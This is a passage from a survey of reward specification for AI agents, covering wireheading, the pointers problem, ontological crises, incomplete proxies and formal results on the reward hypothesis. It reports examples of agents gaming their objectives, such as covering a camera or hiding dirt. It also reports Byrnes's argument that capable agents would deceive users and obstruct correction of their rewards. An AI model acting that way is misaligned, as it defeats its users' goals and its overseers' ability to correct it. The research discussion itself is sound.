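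A clean kitchen is worth 1 and a dirty one 0. If the robot's model gives a 70% chance that the kitchen is clean, the score is 0.7. The model predicts that covering the camera lens with a cloth would leave the dirt where it is, so doing this doesn't raise the score. It would probably lower the score later, because the robot would have trouble finding the dirt.

In one of Hibbard's examples of this effect, a switch keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next setting. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves its sensors alone.

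The incentive depends on the switch being unpredictable. Hibbard pointed out that once an agent has an accurate model of a fully predictable world, it gains nothing by continuing to observe. He also acknowledged that he had argued from two examples and had not proved his claim for a broad class of agents.

An objective defined over the model's states can still reward self-delusion. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a utility function with this flaw. The function depends only on the state of the world, but that state includes the setting of the delusion box, so the function can refer to the reward after the box has altered it. Hibbard replied in private correspondence that his own utility functions were different in spirit. The same problem arises with a robot that maximises "the camera image contains no dirt". This describes a state of the flat, but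 the robot will cover the lens to achieve it, so the designer still has to make sure that the objective refers to the dirt and not to the camera image.

The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that bad models cause failures much simpler than wireheading, and gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. If the cleaning robot's model loses track of dirt that goes under a rug, the robot gets the same score for sweeping dirt under the rug as for removing it.

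### Finding the right concept in the model

Under Hibbard's proposal, the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. He suggested that the designer start with a description, such as text or pictures, and that the agent later look for a matching structure in its model. One of his examples is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent must find both John Smith and his health in whatever model it has learned.

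The description may match nothing in the model, or several things. Hibbard's small environments had three true-or-false variables, so a phrase such as "the variable that is not observed" identified one. A neural network may represent a flat as a list of thousands of numbers, with no label showing which combination stands for dirt.

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth described the underlying difficulty in *The Pointers Problem* in 2020. People care mostly about things they infer, such as cars, trees and other people's happiness, rather than the light that reaches their eyes. Statisticians call such things latent variables. People also care about how these things really are, so a parent who wants a child to be happy would not be satisfied with a convincing video of a happy child. But people pick out what they care about using their own model of the world, which can be wrong. Wentworth's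 example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If ghosts don't exist, it is unclear what a machine should do to help.

The pointers problem is to work out what in the world, or in a machine's model, corresponds to the concepts in a person's model. It includes deciding what counts as a correspondence.

Asking people what they value does not easily settle what the number should measure. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person gives a low rank to worlds where mass graves appear in the news, but can't penalise killings that none of the pictures show. The AI may learn that people prefer mass killings to stay out of the news. It could ask people to rank its actions instead, but they cannot predict everything an action will cause. They may also lack the concepts to understand some actions, as premodern people would have with genetic engineering.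 The AI could instead infer values from what people choose, but someone may value the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices affect, and the AI can't learn this from those choices.

If the machine uses the person's model, it inherits that model's mistakes, but its own, more accurate model may lack the concepts on which the person's values depend.

Many concepts probably do carry over. Wentworth points out that an observer can learn about other trees by examining one, so grouping them would be useful even to a machine with a very different model. Designers can also use language to name a concept without finding the numbers that encode it. The robot planner in *Semantic World Models*, described earlier, asks its world model questions in ordinary words. The answers still depend on the training examples. If the people who labelled the images marked a floor as clean whenever it looked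 clean, the robot can again succeed by sweeping dirt under the rug.

Some researchers conclude that the pointers problem will largely solve itself as models improve, because a capable language model may understand what the residents mean by "mess" better than any designer could define it in a rule. The usual reply is that the designer must still connect the objective to the concept, since an AI can understand a request perfectly and still pursue something else. If its training rewards it for getting a user to press an approval button, it may know exactly what the user wants and deliver something with a flaw that the user won't notice before pressing.

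### When the model's concepts change

An objective that refers to a concept can lose its meaning when the agent improves its model. De Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is the set of states and objects that a model contains. De Blanc imagined an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, so the old definition would no longer apply to anything.

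The cleaning robot could have a more ordinary version of this problem. Its first model might have one category for dirt, while a later one separates dust, stains and worn varnish. If the old penalty for dirt applies to all three, the robot may keep scrubbing a worn floor until it has removed the varnish.

De Blanc's method translates the old utilities into the new model. It assigns each state in the new model a set of probabilities over the states in the old one, and does the same in the opposite direction. It looks for translations that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible, including predictions of what the agent will observe. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states, weighted by that new state's probabilities.

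He tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It first believes that the corridor has four positions, then learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the method matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one and split the new middle position almost evenly between the two old inner positions. The right end kept its utility of 1, and every other position got 0, as most people would expect.

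The answer is less obvious if the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left. The same translation would then give a utility of 1 to the new second position and about 0.5 to the middle, and it is hard to say whether the middle should count as half a success. De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes impractical for large models.

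An objective based on observations avoids the crisis because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejected that option because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that designers want. Observations keep their meaning as an agent learns, but they are also the easiest input for it to manipulate.

A goal can combine properties of both inputs. The robot-arm planner V-JEPA 2 receives its goal as an image. Retraining the model could make the internal features computed from that image useless, but the system could compute new ones from the same image without anyone translating the goal by hand. However, the new features might weight the important details differently.

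### Leaving something out

A designer who finds a stable concept for dirt may still omit other things the residents value, such as quiet or undamaged furniture. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when such an omission makes an agent harmful.

In their model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Increasing any attribute raises the person's true utility but uses more of a limited resource. Increasing an included attribute also raises the proxy, which is the agent's score. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the true utility, the proxy and the resource use all vary continuously with the attributes. The agent keeps changing the world until the proxy reaches, or gets arbitrarily close to, the highest value the resource allows.

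The first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. Suppose the robot stopped while quiet was still above its floor. It could give up a little more quiet, use the freed resource to remove more dirt, and score higher, so it had not yet reached the maximum.

For example, an agent divides 100 units between x and y, starting with 20 in x and 80 in y. The true value is √x + √y, but the agent maximises only √x.

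| x | y | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

At first the proxy works well. Moving one unit from y to x adds about 0.11 to the true value through x and subtracts about 0.06 through y. Past the halfway point, the loss exceeds the gain, and moving the last unit adds 0.05 and subtracts 1. A designer who tested the agent only up to (50, 50) would see the proxy and the true value rise together and could easily conclude that the proxy was sound.

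Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern in a simplified model of a recommender system, which chooses content for users. The designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100. The best allocation gives each attribute 5, for a total of 20. If the designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the objective, maximising their sum gives each about 7.1 and the other two nothing, for a total of about 14.1.

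The first theorem doesn't establish that the final state is worse than the starting point, but a second theorem gives conditions under which maximising any incomplete proxy eventually lowers utility to any chosen level. The lowest possible value of an omitted attribute must be low enough, and a condition called compactness must hold. Roughly, compactness means that moving far enough in any direction always leads to states that are either infeasible or below any chosen level of utility. Without compactness, the guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

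### A philosophical criticism

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the lowest values real features can take may not be low enough for the theorem to apply. Neth considers a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y, whose true value is x + y. The features must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither can fall below 0. An agent that maximises x alone ends near (4.25, 0), which is worth about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at (3, 3), worth 6, but a slight gain if it started at (2, 2), worth 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not determine whether maximising x does harm.

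Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. Neth passes x + y through a curve whose values all lie between 0 and 1. The new function ranks every state in the same order, and maximising x still leads to the same corner. Compactness fails even though the harm is the same.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance holds when every feasible state with the highest true value has at least one omitted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to the best state. Actual Balance holds when some omitted feature starts above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start.

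The square-root example satisfies both Minimal Balance and Actual Balance. Its best state, (50, 50), includes some y. The starting state, (20, 80), is worth 13.4, and no state without y is worth more than 10. If the agent instead started at (20, 20) with 60 units unused, that state would be worth only 8.9. Actual Balance would then fail, and even the crude proxy would improve on the starting state. Minimal Balance would still hold, because the agent would miss the best state.

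Neth also measures how much value is lost by maximising a proxy. In the original example, maximising the proxy gives a true value of 10, which is 4.1 less than the best state (14.1) and 3.4 less than leaving things alone (13.4). Finding and maximising the true value instead would be worthwhile if doing so lost less than 4.1.

Actual Balance is the more useful condition for a designer, because people can often judge whether losing a feature entirely would be worse than the present situation. But all these results describe where optimisation ends, not how soon the harm begins. They also assume that more of every attribute always uses more of the resource. If removing dirt also improves the air, the robot may raise an attribute that nobody included in the objective.

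Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The agent could hold every omitted attribute constant, or people could keep changing the proxy as circumstances change. In the second case, people choose attributes by sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource. In the square-root example, x is more sensitive until (50, 50), where both attributes are equally sensitive and the agent should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a suitable combination of the remedies leads to the best state. Neth objects that a person would have to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Neth's weaker alternative is to stop the agent whenever things get worse. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, but harm that appears late can still go unnoticed.

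### When health costs stood in for health needs

A choice of input has already affected medical care on a large scale. US health systems use software to identify patients who would benefit from extra help with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program that predicted each patient's future health costs. The software reaches 70 million patients a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study, *dissecting algorithmic bias*.

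The program predicted costs accurately. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. The researchers estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the proportion of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5% of all recipients.

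The program only ranked patients, and its ranking was biased from the start, whereas the failure in the square-root example came from an agent pushing the proxy to an extreme. A more accurate prediction of costs would not have helped. Cost and need rise together across the whole population, but the relationship differed between the two groups, and the target did not account for that difference.

Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors on the same patient data and found that the choice of target made a large difference. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the predictor was trained on total costs, and 26.7% when it was trained on the number of active chronic conditions. The software's maker, Optum, repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a score that combined predictions of health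 and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal risk scores by 84%. In October 2019, New York regulators asked Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, to stop using the program unless the company could show that the program did not discriminate.

The correction was possible because hospital records contained a better measure than cost, and because outsiders compared the score with something it did not include.

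### Letting users adjust the reward

David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed making this kind of correction routine in their 2025 essay *The Era of Experience*. They want agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their actions, using what they call grounded rewards. For example, a judgement of a cake is grounded if it comes from someone who has eaten it rather than someone who has only read the recipe. Other grounded signals include heart rate, exam results, energy use and sales.

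The reward network they propose selects and combines such signals to suit the user's goal. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent maximises the resulting reward, and the user's reports of satisfaction adjust the network over time. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimisation at two levels, with user feedback at the top and grounded signals below. If the network leaves out something important, the user can complain and the reward will change. In their version of the paperclip thought experiment, an agent is told to make paperclips, but people would show concern and the reward would change long before the agent had used up the Earth's resources.

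The proposal responds to the omitted-attributes theorem by letting the proxy change. But the proxy's inputs are still observations, including the user's satisfaction. For example, a fitness agent could raise the step count by persuading the user to strap the counter to a dog.

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected to the proposal in an essay later that year. He accepts that developers can often fix today's agents by watching for bad behaviour and changing the reward. In his view, this stops working once an agent can foresee the correction. An agent that plans to maximise its current reward function would score lower on that function if the user changed it, so it has a reason to hide anything that might cause a complaint. An agent that aims for the user's approval instead can get it through deception or pressure. Byrnes argues that such agents would by default care about people's welfare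 only where it affected the agents' reward. He considers designing a reward function that avoids this an unsolved technical problem, though not necessarily an impossible one.

Hibbard's work partly supports this objection. He proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent never gains by changing its utility function if it judges the change by its current function. His theorem concerns changes the agent makes to itself, and Byrnes extends similar reasoning to changes users make. As with the delusion box, the argument is strongest for agents that plan ahead to maximise a known reward.

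Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee of steady improvement requires the agent to change the world slowly enough for people to respond, and they warn that the agent must not hinder people's ability to adjust the objective. Silver and Sutton expect users to notice problems and correct them in time, but Byrnes expects a sufficiently capable agent to interfere with both the noticing and the correcting.

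## Testing whether one number can express a goal

Even if a designer has decided what to measure and trusts the measurements, there may be no single number that ranks the agent's options the way the designer would.

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal, the reward. The hypothesis is about goals, whereas *Reward is Enough* makes a claim about intelligence. Sutton stated the hypothesis informally, and several later papers made it precise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) built on earlier formal work and set out conditions that a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

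They treat a goal as a ranking of gambles over histories, where a history is the sequence of everything the agent observes and does. One such gamble is a 90% chance of a shift with eight deliveries and a 10% chance of a shift with none. The environment limits which gambles an agent can bring about but does not affect how they are ranked. One policy is better than another if, from some point in time onward, the ranking always favours the histories it produces.

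A goal can be inexpressible in several ways. Sometimes no number puts the options in the right order. Sometimes a number does, but it can't be calculated by averaging over the possible outcomes. In other cases averaging works, but the number for an outcome is not a sum of Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. Giving the agent a memory may solve this last problem.

### Five questions about a goal

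In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions under which expected utility can represent a ranking of gambles. A designer can check each condition by asking a question about the goal.

Completeness requires that the designer can compare every two options, so that of any two gambles, one is at least as good as the other. Indifference counts as a comparison. Someone choosing between a job as a teacher and a job as a musician may find neither better. If they were indifferent, a small raise for the teaching job would make them prefer it. If they still find neither better after the raise, they haven't ranked the two jobs, and their preferences are incomplete.

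One test is whether the comparisons ever form a cycle, which transitivity rules out. A tenant who prefers the central flat to the cheap one, the cheap one to the large one, and the large one to the central one has no best flat.

Independence requires that an unrelated possibility not change a comparison. If A is at least as good as B, then a gamble between A and C must be at least as good as a gamble between B and C with the same odds. Suppose someone who prefers tea to coffee uses a faulty machine that dispenses water 30% of the time, whichever button they press. They should still press the button for tea. If water comes out, the choice made no difference, and if it doesn't, they get the drink they prefer.

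Continuity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. For example, suppose a commuter prefers getting a seat on the express train to taking the slow bus, and prefers the bus to missing the express and being late. At some chance of getting on the express, the commuter should be indifferent between trying for it and taking the bus.

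These four conditions guarantee that each history has a utility and that expected utility ranks the gambles. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) also requires memorylessness, which means that adding the same past to two possible futures must not change which is better. A diner who usually prefers soup to salad, but prefers salad after having soup, violates this condition.

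Bowling and colleagues use a related condition called temporal γ-indifference, which also covers how strongly one future is preferred. Let t be one step, and let t·A be the gamble A with that step placed before it. For each step there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all gambles A and B,

w(t·A) + (1 − w)B ∼ w(t·B) + (1 − w)A, where w = 1/(1 + γ(t)).

The sign ∼ means "exactly as good as". Suppose t is an hour's wait, A is a concert and B is a film. If γ(t) is 1, both chances are one half, so a gamble with even odds of seeing the concert in an hour or the film now must be exactly as good as one with even odds of seeing the film in an hour or the concert now. Someone who prefers the concert and is impatient would choose the second gamble, so their γ(t) must be less than 1. The condition means that the step t multiplies the difference in value between any two futures by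 γ(t).

### Why the conditions produce a reward

Bowling and colleagues proved that a ranking meets all five conditions if and only if some Markov reward and some discount for each step reproduce it. The proof is short. The first four conditions provide a utility u, which the theorist can shift so that the empty history has a utility of 0. Let r(t) be the utility of a history that consists of the step t alone. Now apply temporal γ-indifference, with any history h as A and the empty history as B. Taking expected utilities on both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

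u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

The utility of a history is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. Applying this equation repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …. This is the usual return, except that the discount can differ from step to step.

Without the fifth condition, the reward for a step can still be defined as the utility of the history that includes it minus the utility of the history before it. These differences add up to the right total, but each one can depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Most proofs that "no reward" expresses a goal therefore apply only to Markov rewards and don't rule out rewards that depend on the full history.

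Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh showed that under memorylessness, a goal can be expressed with two numbers for each transition: a reward and a multiplier for all later rewards. An environment with 10 states and 4 actions has at most 400 transitions, so it needs at most 800 numbers. Assigning a separate utility to every 20-step history could require more than 10³². Their multiplier can exceed 1, which makes later rewards count for more. If Bowling and colleagues also allow multipliers above 1, their condition becomes equivalent to memorylessness.

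### Goals that no number can rank

The person with two job offers cannot express their preferences with one number per job. Suppose the teaching job gets 5, or 5.1 with the raise. The person considers the musician's job neither better nor worse than either version, so its number would have to equal both 5 and 5.1. Any number a designer assigns to it will rank it above or below at least one version of the teaching job, which the person did not do.

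A single number also cannot express a strict priority. Suppose a hospital wants its delivery robot to put patients' safety before punctuality, so that no saving in time justifies any increase in the chance of an injury. The hospital prefers a punctual delivery to a late one, and a late one to an injury. A gamble between a punctual delivery and an injury is then better than a late delivery if the chance of injury is zero, but worse if the chance is even slightly higher. Continuity fails because there is no chance of injury at which the two options are equally good.

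A large penalty only approximates this priority. With a penalty equivalent to a million minutes, the robot will still accept a one-in-two-million chance of injury to save one minute, because the expected penalty is half a minute. Raising the penalty lowers the risk the robot will accept, but never to zero.

If the chance of injury can take any value from 0 to 1, no score can reproduce the order, even if the scores are never averaged. For each chance of injury, a punctual trip must score higher than a late one, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different chances cannot overlap, because every trip with a lower chance of injury must score above every trip with a higher one. Each gap therefore contains a different fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as there are chances between 0 and 1. This is impossible, because the fractions can be put in a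 numbered list and the chances cannot. With a short list of routes, the robot can reproduce the order by numbering them from worst to best.

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that if a ranking meets the three von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions other than continuity, it can be represented by giving each outcome a list of numbers instead of one. The agent averages each entry separately, then compares the first averages, moving to the second only if the first are equal, and so on down the list. These utilities are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, letter by letter.

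Hausner's theorem does not specify how many entries the list needs. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, proved that two are enough when one kind of outcome is infinitely worse than the others and preferences among the other, safe outcomes meet all four conditions. Each safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). The first entry of a gamble is minus the chance of the unsafe outcome. Two gambles with a 1% chance of it both have −0.01 there, so their second entries determine which is better.

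The paper also extends these lists to sequences of steps. With memorylessness, the list for a history is the reward list for its first step plus a transformed version of the list for the rest. If the discounts are below 1, some policy that depends only on the current state and does not randomise is best from every starting state. Such a policy also exists with ordinary rewards, so its existence does not depend on continuity.

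Strict priorities can still lead to odd behaviour. The robot would accept an hour's delay to reduce the chance of an injury by one in a billion, and if every trip carried some risk, it would never leave the pharmacy. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that rule out trade-offs may be uncommon, and that a simpler scalar reward may be enough in a known, fixed environment.

### Goals whose number is not an average

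Hospitals more often set a limit. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári, the agent maximises one reward function while others restrict which policies it may use. Szepesvári considers this the easiest way to specify many practical problems.

Bowling and colleagues use a small environment with four possible histories to show that such a goal can break both independence and continuity. The hospital robot's routes A, B and C show the same thing. The hospital wants the shortest average trip with an average collision chance of at most 3%, and it prefers any plan within that limit to any plan above it.

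| Plan | Average minutes | Chance of collision | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0% | Yes |
| Always B | 5 | 5% | No |
| Always C | 7 | 2% | Yes |
| A half the time, B half the time | 7.5 | 2.5% | Yes |
| C two-thirds of the time, B one-third | 6.3 | 3% | Yes |

The hospital prefers A to B because B exceeds the limit. Independence requires this preference to hold when each route is mixed equally with A. Mixing A with itself still gives A, which takes 10 minutes. Mixing B with A gives an average of 7.5 minutes and stays within the limit, so the hospital prefers this mixture to A, reversing its original preference.

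The hospital prefers C to A and A to B, so continuity requires some mixture of C and B to be exactly as good as A. If the robot takes C at least two-thirds of the time, the mixture is better than A because it is within the limit and faster. If the robot takes C less often, the mixture exceeds the limit and is worse than A. No mixture is exactly as good as A, so the hospital's preferences violate continuity.

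The best plan, in the last row, requires the robot to randomise. A single score for each route cannot rank this plan above all others. With a collision penalty of about 67, B and C have equal scores, so mixing them ties for the highest score, but so does always taking B, which the hospital forbids.

A single number can still rank these plans. For example, a plan within the limit could score 1,000 minus its average minutes, and a plan above the limit could score the negative of its chance of collision. But the score of a mixture of routes is not the average of the routes' scores, so a robot cannot score a plan by scoring each trip and averaging the results.

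Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a general version of this result. They considered agents with several rewards and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on each. One Markov reward can reproduce the whole ranking, in the same environment and with the same discount, only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum, a result they compare with Harsanyi's theorem about combining people's preferences. They tested four other rules. Apart from special cases, such as one reward always being the lowest, no Markov reward reproduces any of them:

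- maximise the most important return, and use the others only to break ties
- maximise the lowest return
- reach a required level on as many returns as possible
- maximise one return once another has reached a required level.

For all but the first of these rules, a single number can rank the policies. The lowest return is a number, and so is the count of levels reached. The problem arises with averaging, as in the ward that needs both medicines and meals. If the hospital ranks policies by the lower of the two average counts, a robot that delivers only medicines scores 0, and so does one that delivers only meals. But a robot that tosses a coin before each shift to choose between them scores above 0. This violates independence, which requires a mixture of two equally good policies to be exactly as good as either one.

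### Goals that need a memory

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer can always convey a task to a learning agent through rewards. The designer can define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of histories. A ranking of histories might, for example, place reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps above reaching an intermediate point in under twenty. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each type of task, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or establish that none exists.

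Their counterexamples are of two types. In one, which Bowling and colleagues call entailment, whether an action is good depends on what the agent does elsewhere. Suppose a robot passes through two corridors and can keep left or right in each, and the hospital wants it to keep to the same side in both. The acceptable policies are left-left and right-right. A Markov reward gives each choice a value that does not depend on the other choice. Left-left and right-right therefore have the same total value as left-right and right-left, because each pair of policies includes every choice once. So the two acceptable policies cannot both be worth more than either unacceptable one.

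Whether a reward can express a goal also depends on how strict the test is. If the hospital only wants the robot to keep left at least once, a reward of 1 for each left gives left-left 2 points, the two mixed policies 1 point each and right-right 0, so every acceptable policy scores higher than the unacceptable one. But if Alice insists that all acceptable policies have equal value, no reward works, because any reward that makes those three policies equal also gives right-right the same value.

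Memory solves the problem in the corridor task. If the state records which side the robot took in the first corridor, the designer can give a reward of 1 for keeping to that side in the second. The reward is still Markov, because the current state contains the relevant fact. But remembering 20 independent yes-or-no facts can multiply the number of states by about a million.

The other type of counterexample involves situations that never arise. Suppose the hospital accepts only a policy that never enters the east wing but would keep left if it did. A policy that never enters the wing but would keep right if it did produces exactly the same history, so it must have the same value. Bowling and colleagues don't consider this a failure of reward, because they define goals as preferences about what happens. A designer who cares about the robot's behaviour in the east wing could start some of its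 training runs there.

Attitudes to risk can also require a memory. Suppose the utility of a shift is the square root of the points earned in it. A delivery worth 7 points adds about 2.6 to the utility of a shift with no points yet, but only 1 to a shift that already has 9 points, because √16 − √9 = 1. The utility meets all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, yet no fixed reward for the delivery is right in both cases.

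Skalse and Abate proved that this applies to risk aversion in general. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov rewards that rank every conceivable history in the same order must have returns that differ only by a positive scale factor and a constant. Economists' standard formulas for risk aversion transform returns nonlinearly, so no second Markov reward can reproduce them. The theorem covers histories that may be impossible in a particular environment. If no state can be reached by more than one path, as in a branching tree, each final state identifies its history, and a designer can attach any utility to it. Skalse and Abate consider this a poor solution because it requires detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would mean something different in another one.

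Bowling and colleagues describe a goal that subtracts a penalty for variance from the average return. An agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses to receive 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first result gives a total of 1 with no variance. If the penalty for each unit of variance is above 2, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first result.

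Combining two goals that each pass the test can produce one that fails. Suppose a student values play today at 0.5 and play on any later day at 0. A day of work is worth 0.4, with a discount factor of 0.9 per day. Working every day is worth 4, while playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 0.5 + 3.6, or 4.1, so the student plays. If the student recalculates each day, the result is always the same, and the student never works and gets only 0.5. The combined goal violates memorylessness, even though play and work each satisfy it alone. Playing for a day and then working is better than starting work at once, but if a day of play is added before both plans, starting work at once after that day is better. To carry out the original plan, the student would have to remember that the day of play was over.

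### Goals about what the agent could have done

A hospital may also want its robot to always be able to return to its charger. The robot doesn't have to return to meet this goal, so a record of its movements does not show whether it met it. The robot could make the same deliveries over a whole shift in a room with an open door as in an identical room whose door had locked behind it, but it could reach its charger only from the first room.

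Skalse and Abate call such goals modal, because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. The reward for a modal goal can depend on the environment's transition function as well as on the current state and action. Skalse and Abate proved that for any one environment, an ordinary Markov reward can rank policies the same way. For example, the designer could list the rooms from which the robot cannot return and penalise entering them. But no single ordinary reward works in every environment, unless the dependence on the transition function makes no real difference. The designer would have to update the list if the hospital installed new doors.

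Such a goal can protect against errors in a simulator. A robot that learns only to avoid unsafe rooms may stop just outside one, where a small error in the simulated floor could cause it to end up inside. Also avoiding places from which it could quickly enter an unsafe room gives the robot a margin for such errors.

### Reward as a language

Defenders of reward can reply that a designer only needs the agent to behave well, and a reward exists for any fixed behaviour. For any policy that specifies one action for each state, a reward of 1 for taking that action and 0 for any other makes the policy optimal.

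The reply is correct, but it solves a much easier problem. The designer must already know what the agent should do in every state, which is usually what the agent is meant to work out. The reward is also a poor measure of other policies. A robot that follows the prescribed route but stops one step short of the ward gets nearly the full reward, while one that delivers the medicine by an equally good route may get none. Skalse and Abate point out that training in complex environments rarely finds the optimal policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

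Abel and Ho hold that a reward gets its meaning from preferences, and they treat the theorems as showing which preferences a given language of goals can express. In their comparison, goals with constraints, strict priorities or conditions on the order of events can all express more preferences than Markov rewards can. Predicting the whole distribution of returns adds no expressive power if the agent still ranks its actions by the average return. Markov rewards have a practical advantage because an agent can compute their values efficiently, one step at a time.

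Different rewards can also make the same behaviour optimal. Suppose a designer helps a robot learn by giving it 1 point for each metre it moves towards the ward. If the robot loses no points for moving away, it can earn unlimited points by going back and forth. If it loses 1 point for each metre it moves away, a round trip earns nothing. Abel and Ho cite a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues that generalises this. A designer can assign any number Φ(s) to each state s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ without changing which behaviour is optimal.

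No alternative language is best for everything. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal. Two of them are reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward, and linear temporal logic, whose formulas describe the order of events, such as visiting the pharmacy before the ward. Each can express goals that the other cannot. Some of the most general languages can express every goal that the languages ranked below them can, but the researchers suspect that no practical method can optimise them in general.

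### Whether a rational goal must meet the conditions

Another defence is that goals which break the conditions are irrational, so nobody needs a reward for them. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people often break the conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that their theorem applies to goals that can be stated rationally, and that people's behaviour is distinct from the goals they pursue. This leaves open whether rationality requires every condition.

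The best-known argument against circular preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off. A tenant who has such preferences would pay a little to swap a large flat for a cheap one, then the cheap one for a central one, then the central one for the original large one. The tenant ends up with the same flat and less money.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends a money pump against incomplete preferences in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A simple version uses the two job offers. Someone who has the teaching job with the raise can swap it for the musician's job. They have no preference between the two, so they may accept. They can then swap the musician's job for the teaching job without the raise, and again they may accept. If they make both swaps, they end up with a worse job than they started with.

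Elliott Thornley, also a philosopher, objected in the 2023 essay *There are no coherence theorems* that incomplete preferences permit these trades but do not require them. The person can avoid the loss by never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, they may give up the teaching job with the raise for music, but they then refuse the teaching job without the raise. Gustafsson assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead, and Thornley rejects that assumption.

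The rule protects the person even though their preferences stay incomplete, but it requires remembering past offers. An agent that follows it cannot decide from its current options alone, so even if incomplete preferences are rational, they do not fit a Markov reward. Thornley has a practical reason to defend incomplete preferences. He has proposed training AI agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they would not give anything up to influence when it happens.

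John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that an agent with incomplete preferences can still gain by committing to a plan in advance. For example, suppose a coin toss gives someone either a teaching job or a music job, and they may then swap it for the other job with a raise. If they always keep the job they get, they have an even chance of each job without a raise. If they always swap, they have the same chances with a raise, which is clearly better. They therefore have a strong reason to commit to swapping before the toss, even if they haven't decided whether teaching is better than music.

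## Combining several concerns into one score

A hospital may want its delivery robot to be fast, safe and quiet, but an ordinary planning algorithm can compare routes only after someone has turned those measures into one number. Researchers call the rule that does this a scalarisation function. To build one, a designer puts the measures on a common scale, gives each a weight, chooses how to combine them, and checks the result on cases where people already agree about the right choice.

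### Scales and weights

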